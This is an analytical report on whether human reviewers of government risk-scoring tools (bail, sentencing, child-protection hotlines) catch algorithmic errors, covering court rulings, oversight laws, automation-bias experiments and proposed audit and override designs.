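The best-known American ruling is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. When the judge sentenced him to prison, he mentioned Loomis's high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret and the scores described groups of offenders rather than him.

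The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must also warn judges about its limits, including its secrecy, its reliance on group data and concerns about racial disparities.

The restrictions in State v. Loomis are difficult to enforce. The judge who sentenced Loomis said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and no one can check that claim from a single case. A judge who relied heavily on a score can usually cite other reasons from the file. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

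California's privacy regulations contain one of the clearest American definitions of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such software for significant decisions, including some about education, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. But the rules apply only to businesses, so they don't give a defendant, a public school pupil or a family reported to a county hotline any right to a reviewer.

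### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from several countries. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials remained free to disagree with the software, and some required their involvement to be meaningful. His argument against them has four steps:

1. These policies protect people only if reviewers can notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it.
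2. The evidence shows that people mostly can't do this.
3. The policies therefore make flawed tools look safe, and governments adopt tools that they would otherwise have to reject or defend.
4. When a tool causes harm, blame falls on the front-line worker who failed to stop it, rather than on the officials who bought it or the company that built it.

The first step is sound for any policy meant to prevent harm, as Article 14 is. Lawmakers have long known about the danger in the second step. In 1992, those drafting the EU's earlier data protection law warned that officials might give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective answer. The AI Act addresses the same worry by requiring that overseers be made aware of it.

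The law shows signs of the third step. The AI Act bans software that predicts crimes solely from a person's profile or personality, but the ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. A human role can therefore help keep a tool legal, though it does not remove the tool from the high-risk category. Allegheny County has likewise answered fears of automation by pointing out that staff make every decision. It is much harder to show that governments would have rejected particular tools if they could not have promised a human reviewer. Some might have adopted the tools anyway, with no one able to stop a bad recommendation.

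The fourth step resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a worker with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. But following a recommendation can also protect a worker from blame, as it may have done for Kentucky's judges. An oversight law could remove that protection by making the worker responsible for failing to notice the system's error. No study has tested how the public or employers assign blame in these cases, so this step is plausible but unproven.

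### Whether people can catch the errors

Green's evidence includes experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked 554 people recruited online to read short profiles of real defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial. The participants who also saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They could not tell how accurate their own predictions or the score's had been, and the score tended to push their estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones.

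A second study the same year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added lending decisions and tested several ways of presenting the score. Some improved performance, but with every one, people failed to rely on the score more when it was accurate and less when it was not. Oversight laws rest on the assumption that reviewers can do this.

Scores can also change how people weigh risk against other aims. In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 participants, Green and Chen found that a score made people more sensitive to increases in a defendant's risk when deciding whom to detain, and more reluctant to lend in a task about government loans. Because of these shifts, better predictions did not simply lead to better decisions.

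Much broader evidence points the same way. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
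|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

The hotel review task is typical of those where the AI did better than people, and the bird task of those where it did worse. People who know the subject well seem better at judging when to trust the machine. These findings are a problem for oversight laws, because agencies usually buy a tool believing that it predicts better than their staff, and review tends to reduce accuracy when that belief is right. Review is more likely to help if the agency is wrong, as Dane County may have been.

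In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Many of the studies they covered involved pilots or people monitoring machinery, who work under different conditions from a judge. If the conclusion carries over, neither Article 14's duty of awareness nor Wisconsin's written warnings will reduce the bias much on its own.

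In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. Civil servants in the last experiment did not show this pattern. The Dutch government had recently been caught wrongly accusing thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that this scandal had made officials more alert, but written guidance is a weaker warning than a national scandal.

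Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's research centre tested whether human overseers would prevent discrimination by an AI. They asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that staff needed guidance on when to override the AI.

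Even a careful professional could fail this test, because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified and that a tool recommends 60 of the men and 50 of the women. Nothing in a rejected woman's file shows that she is one of the ten who would have been chosen at the men's rate. The gap is obvious from the totals, but no amount of training could enable a reviewer to find it by checking one case at a time.

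### What the experiments leave out

Defenders of human review reply that its value lies in finding facts the model lacks, which these experiments didn't allow. Green and Chen's participants read a short profile containing much the same facts as the model used. They could not question the defendant, phone a relative or open an old file. Without new facts, they could improve on the score only by weighing the recorded ones better than a statistical model, which people seldom manage. The experiments are good evidence that people don't know when to trust a score, but they can't show what people do with facts that the model didn't have.

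The field evidence from child protection supports this reply. Allegheny's staff did not follow many of the miscalculated scores, and Colorado's teams chose better among children with similar scores. Workers in both places could consider the family's records and a new allegation.

A second reply, that people recruited online have no training and nothing at stake, is weaker. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were professionals deciding about real defendants, yet most did worse than the algorithm. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants were also professionals, although their decisions were hypothetical. Access to useful information seems to distinguish the successful cases more than professional status does, and some judges used even a thin report well. Green's second step is therefore too strong as a general claim about people, but it fairly describes reviewers who have little information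 beyond what the score uses. An oversight law that allows such review gives people little protection.

### A right that doesn't depend on accuracy

Some defenders of human review would keep it even if it did not improve accuracy. They argue that a person who may lose her liberty or her child is entitled to have someone listen to her, give reasons she can dispute and answer for the decision. In their view, software cannot do these things in the required sense because it cannot be ashamed, disciplined or voted out. France adopted a rule consistent with this view in 1978, barring courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality.

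The legal scholar Aziz Huq disputes this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Human officials often give poor reasons or conceal their real ones, and people can build procedures for challenging a machine's results. He thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better. The harm from human discretion also falls on people with claims of their own. If following the score in the mid-Atlantic city would have prevented some offences, it is hard to justify the judges' less accurate decisions to the victims by appealing to the defendants' dignity.

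The argument from accountability also doesn't justify every kind of review. An official who glances at a score and approves it hasn't listened to anyone, so the argument counts against token oversight at least as strongly as Green's does. The person who answers for a decision doesn't have to be the one who makes it. Green proposes that before the public approves a tool, agencies should have to show that it is appropriate and that people can oversee it as planned. Responsibility would then rest with the leaders who chose the tool.

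The argument best supports a hearing on request, which the GDPR and the British Act already provide for some automated decisions. An appeal can also make decisions more accurate. A defendant who missed court dates because he was in jail can say so, and the reviewer then has a specific fact to check instead of guessing which of a hundred scores is wrong.

But people can appeal only if they know about the score, and the Wisconsin students learned of theirs from a reporter. Appeals also correct only unwarranted interventions. A parent can object to an investigation and a defendant can object to jail, but a child is unlikely to ask for a review when a hotline wrongly closes a report about them.

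## How to run a review process and test whether it works

Appeals reveal only some mistakes, so an agency also has to check whether its reviewers help. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates privacy in the EU's own institutions, uses a similar test in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

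### Conditions that an agency can check

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the result, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An agency can check the working conditions that shape its staff's intentions, even though its records don't show the intentions themselves.

| Genuine oversight requires reviewers who | Warning sign in the records | Innocent explanation |
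|---|---|---|
| Have relevant information that the score lacks | Reasons for overrides repeat facts that the score already counts | The form offers no better option |
| Know what the score predicts and leaves out | Reasons misdescribe the score | The agency has just changed the tool |
| Have the time and authority to depart from it | Override rates near zero, or decisions within seconds of opening a file | The tool is good and the cases are simple |
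| Face no one-sided penalty for departing from it | Overrides almost all in one direction | The official threshold is too high or too low |
| Have their departures measured | Boilerplate reasons, or no link between overrides and outcomes | Another office holds the outcome data |

The Dutch data protection regulator expects reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. To check whether its reviewers can do this, an agency can list the score's inputs beside everything the reviewers see. If the two lists match, training won't help much because the reviewers have no additional information to consider.

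Reviewers also need to know what the score predicts. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline workers treated some cases as high-risk when a model predicting foster care did not, perhaps because those families needed help short of removal. A screener who knows that the model predicts foster care won't take a low score as proof that a child is safe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases that the system got wrong. An agency could also give reviewers a list of ten facts and ask which ones the score takes into account.

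Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could formally override the result, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. A low override rate in such an office would not show that the advisers agreed with the software. Haste can also make people follow software more closely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Their final answers gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, and time pressure seemed to increase the AI's influence.

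Penalties for overriding can be subtle. Staff in Australia's "Robodebt" scheme were supposed to check automated demands to repay welfare benefits, but their targets rewarded volume, and many staff let the demands through without proper review. In New York City, the official assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80 per cent of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that advice about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). Judges may fear blame for releasing someone, or they may tolerate less risk than the assessment's designers. If they tolerate less risk, the city should debate the threshold openly instead of leaving judges to set their own.

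A good form makes departures from a risk tool easier to measure. The Maryland Department of Juvenile Services uses one that lists reasons for departing from its detention tool, requires an explanation for "other" and records the supervisor's name. It has separate boxes for obstacles such as a full shelter or a parent who refuses to cooperate. An audit should count these cases separately, because detaining a child when no shelter has a bed is not a judgement about the child's risk.

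California courts must report release rates and how many released people appear in court. A county can't judge overrides from those figures unless it also records what the tool recommended in each case.

### Recording decisions so that someone can judge them

Before a county hotline tests its call screeners, it should publish its aims, the outcome it will use to measure each one, and the result that would make it change its process.

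For each report, the screener reads the file and writes down a provisional decision and an estimate of the risk before seeing the score. If she saw the score first and agreed with it, nobody could tell whether she had followed it or reached the same view independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts a case as over-reliance only if a person's first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the person switched.

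*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports clinicians' diagnoses of ear images before and after they saw an AI's diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Their final diagnosis was correct in 96 per cent of the 395 assessments where they then accepted the AI's answer, and in 32 per cent of the 104 where they rejected it. A child protection hotline could keep the same kind of records, although a child's later injury is a much less certain guide to the right decision than a confirmed diagnosis.

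Asking people for their own judgement before they see the algorithm's can also change their decisions. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, report that people reading medical scans agreed with an AI less often if they had first recorded a provisional answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. The extra step did not take them longer. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which doctors who saw an AI's opinion before making their own assessment scored 85 per cent on diagnostic cases, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first did 8.9 per cent better. A hotline with a good tool might therefore lose some accuracy by asking for judgements first. It could test this by asking for them first in a random third of cases and checking whether those decisions are worse.

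Screeners should give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the score, because otherwise agreeing is less work. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10 per cent, that includes different kinds of result. Where shifts and languages allow, the hotline should assign reports to screeners at random so that no screener gets all the hard ones.

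The software should calculate every score but hide a random half of them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) warn in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that this design can give misleading results when screeners change with experience. A screener may come to trust the score too much, grow tired of its warnings or learn when to believe it, and any of these can affect how she handles the next case in which the score is hidden. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with this problem.

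In one proposed design, some reviewers always see the score, some never do, and others gain or lose access on staggered dates. Comparing long-standing users with people who have just gained access shows the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost access with people who never had it shows whether using the score has changed reviewers' own skill. The precision of these comparisons depends heavily on the number of reviewers, so a hotline with twelve screeners would get only a rough answer.

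Finally, the hotline needs outcomes from a source that its decisions don't control, such as hospital records.

### Testing whether reviewers know more than the score

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised the test that researchers later adapted for college advisers. They applied it to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the gut at three American emergency departments. A standard score adds up facts such as blood pressure and pulse to estimate which of these patients need hospital care. The researchers tested whether doctors' decisions to admit or discharge patients used information that the score leaves out.

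The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts in the score. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would not have changed the number of mistakes, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In 42 pairs, swapping would have made the decisions worse, because the doctors had admitted the patient who needed care and discharged the one who didn't. In 2 pairs, swapping would have made them better. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, a swap would have been as likely to improve the decisions as to worsen them, and a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries.

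Yet the doctors were less accurate than a simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1. Their decisions were right for 55 per cent of patients, while the rule would have been right for 60 per cent and missed hardly any more of those who needed care. Auditors who compared only accuracy might have recommended replacing the doctors with the rule, which would have lost what the doctors knew.

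Identical pairs are rare when a tool uses a hundred facts. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead look for groups of cases that no model of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. In symbols, a group $S$ qualifies if

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X),\,Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

for every such model $f$, where $X$ is the recorded facts, $Y$ is the outcome and $\alpha$ is a small number. This means that within the group, no model's predictions rise or fall much with the outcomes. If a reviewer's predictions do, she is adding something that the models can't. In one X-ray task, models were more accurate than doctors overall, but doctors' judgement improved the predictions for a group containing nearly 30 per cent of patients.

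The test is harder to apply when a decision changes the outcome, as jail or an investigation may. The screeners' written estimates help because the hotline can compare reports it closed without an investigation that had the same score and similar records, and check whether the children whom screeners rated as riskier later came to more harm. Investigations can't explain a difference within this group.

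Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that a reviewer's information, even if accurate, has value only if it could change which action is best. Suppose a court detains people whose risk is above 50 per cent, and a defendant's score implies a risk of 20 per cent. The judge then revises her estimate to 5 or 35 per cent, depending on what she learns about him. Her prediction improves, but she should release him either way. If the threshold were 30 per cent, the same information could change her decision.

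The three researchers tested this with an X-ray model and five radiologists looking for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. The radiologists' readings had some estimated value in all 25 when a 50 per cent probability was enough to justify acting, but none in 18 of them when the same radiologists read the same images and the threshold was 83 per cent.

A busy agency should therefore give most of its reviewers' time to cases where new facts could plausibly change the decision. But as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out, oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If a child protection hotline sends reviewers only borderline scores, they will miss an endangered child whose score is far too low. The hotline should also send them a random sample of the other cases.

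### An audit with numbers

Suppose the hotline receives 10,000 reports a year on which staff have a choice, each about one child, and hides the score for half of them. Within a year, 16 per cent of the children in the group without scores go to hospital with an injury, compared with 14 per cent in the group with scores. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

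$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.16\times0.84 + 0.14\times0.86\,]}{0.02^2} \approx 5{,}000$$

children. A full year of reports is just enough, or not quite enough if many of the children are siblings, whose outcomes tend to be alike. The Dane County bail data show how little a smaller trial can settle. With 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 10.

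The hotline now knows that showing the score probably helps, but not whether overriding it does. To find out, it could let a random half of all proposed overrides stand and send the other half to a second official to decide afresh, so that a person would still make every decision.

Suppose injuries follow in 15 per cent of the cases where the override stands and 20 per cent of those that the second official decides. Detecting this difference takes about 900 proposed overrides in each group. If screeners want to override one score in ten, the test needs about 18,000 scored reports, or nearly two years' work. The hotline should also compare how many families were investigated in each group, since harsh overrides might prevent injuries only by increasing the number of investigations.

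A trial that compared all reports under two override policies would be far less efficient. It would need more than 80,000 reports in each group to detect a 5-point difference in a tenth of the cases, because that is only half a point overall.

Managers may also want to know which screeners are best. Suppose one has handled 300 reports, and 15 per cent of the children were later injured. The standard error is

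$$\sqrt{0.15\times0.85/300} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points, so her long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 19 per cent. If 50 equally skilled screeners each handled 300 similar reports, the best would typically have a rate of about 10 per cent and the worst about 20, purely by luck. A screener whose true rate is 14 per cent would look worse than one whose true rate is 16 about a quarter of the time.

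### Choosing an override policy

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy suits every group of reviewers, because some improve on the score while others would do better to follow it.

Open discretion lets reviewers act on facts that nobody foresaw, but it also lets them act on hunches. It makes more sense when reviewers have information that the score left out. Teams in the large Colorado county could weigh a new allegation, for example, whereas some judges have little more than the score and the facts behind it.

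Requiring a supervisor's approval discourages careless overrides and adds a second reader. But federal probation officers needed approval, and their overrides still made predictions worse. An approval rule can also favor one decision over another. If screeners need a signature to close a flagged report but not to investigate an unflagged one, investigating is easier. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that more than one person review high-stakes decisions independently, which is more demanding than requiring a second signature.

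Cohen and colleagues describe overrides as an "escape hatch" from the score. An agency can limit overrides to listed reasons, such as an error in the record or proof that a defendant missed court because he was in jail. It can then compare outcomes for each reason and remove those that don't help. But the rarest facts won't be on any list. An "other" box lets people cite those facts, but it also lets them act on hunches, so someone has to read what they write there.

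Tying override rights to measured skill would keep the best reviewers' contribution and limit the damage from the rest, but luck can distort the measurements. If screeners' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck adds about the same amount of variation after 300 cases each, a screener who looks 4 points better than average is probably only about 2 points better. If the same 4-point gap appeared over 3,000 cases, the best estimate of the true gap would be about 3.6 points.

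Another objection to this policy is that two defendants with the same record would have different chances of an override depending on their judge. Judges may also see the rule as an attack on their independence. Reviewers might avoid difficult cases to protect their figures, which is another reason to assign cases at random. People who lose the right to override can show that they have improved only if the agency keeps recording their provisional judgements.

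The Colorado trial gives some reason to favour team decisions, although it did not compare teams with individuals. Teams cost more, and members may agree with whoever speaks first. Asking each member to write down their view before the discussion would reduce that risk.

An agency can also drop the score, which is reasonable if a fair trial of the score finds no useful benefit, particularly where a label might do harm. Dropping it saves money and avoids false precision, but leaves people to rely on unaided judgement, which may be less accurate or less even-handed. The EDPS advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly. If reviewers often have to correct bad scores, the agency should fix or drop the tool, even if the reviewers correct them well.

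### Faulty scores and the right to contest them

Reviewers are poor at noticing when software is faulty. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

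Simple automatic checks could have exposed the fault in Allegheny County's software much sooner. Correct scores would have flagged 26 per cent of the reports that researchers later examined, but the software flagged fewer than 9 per cent. In an average week, that meant about 13 flags instead of 39, far too large a gap to be chance. An alarm that compared the weekly count with the number expected from tests on old cases would probably have gone off within days. Recalculating five randomly chosen scores would almost certainly have revealed an error too, because only 22 per cent of the displayed scores were correct.

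An agency should run both checks every week and after every software update. It should also compare the facts behind a sample of scores with the original files, since a score can be calculated correctly from the wrong person's record. The EDPS recommends giving staff the authority to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a fault. Its checklist also suggests planting errors to see whether reviewers notice them. An agency can plant these in old cases, so that no family or defendant suffers if a reviewer misses one.

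The person affected may be the only one who knows that a record is wrong. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising draft guidelines from the Dutch regulator, writes that an explanation should let people check the data and use their right to challenge the decision. A defendant would need to see the score, what it predicts and the facts used to calculate it, early enough to respond before the hearing. Someone other than the original reviewer should then decide the challenge and be able to correct the record and recalculate the score.

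When the hotline closes a report about a child, the teacher or doctor who called could ask for a second look. If a mother proves that the software counted another woman's arrest as hers, the agency should correct her score and search its other files for the same mistake.
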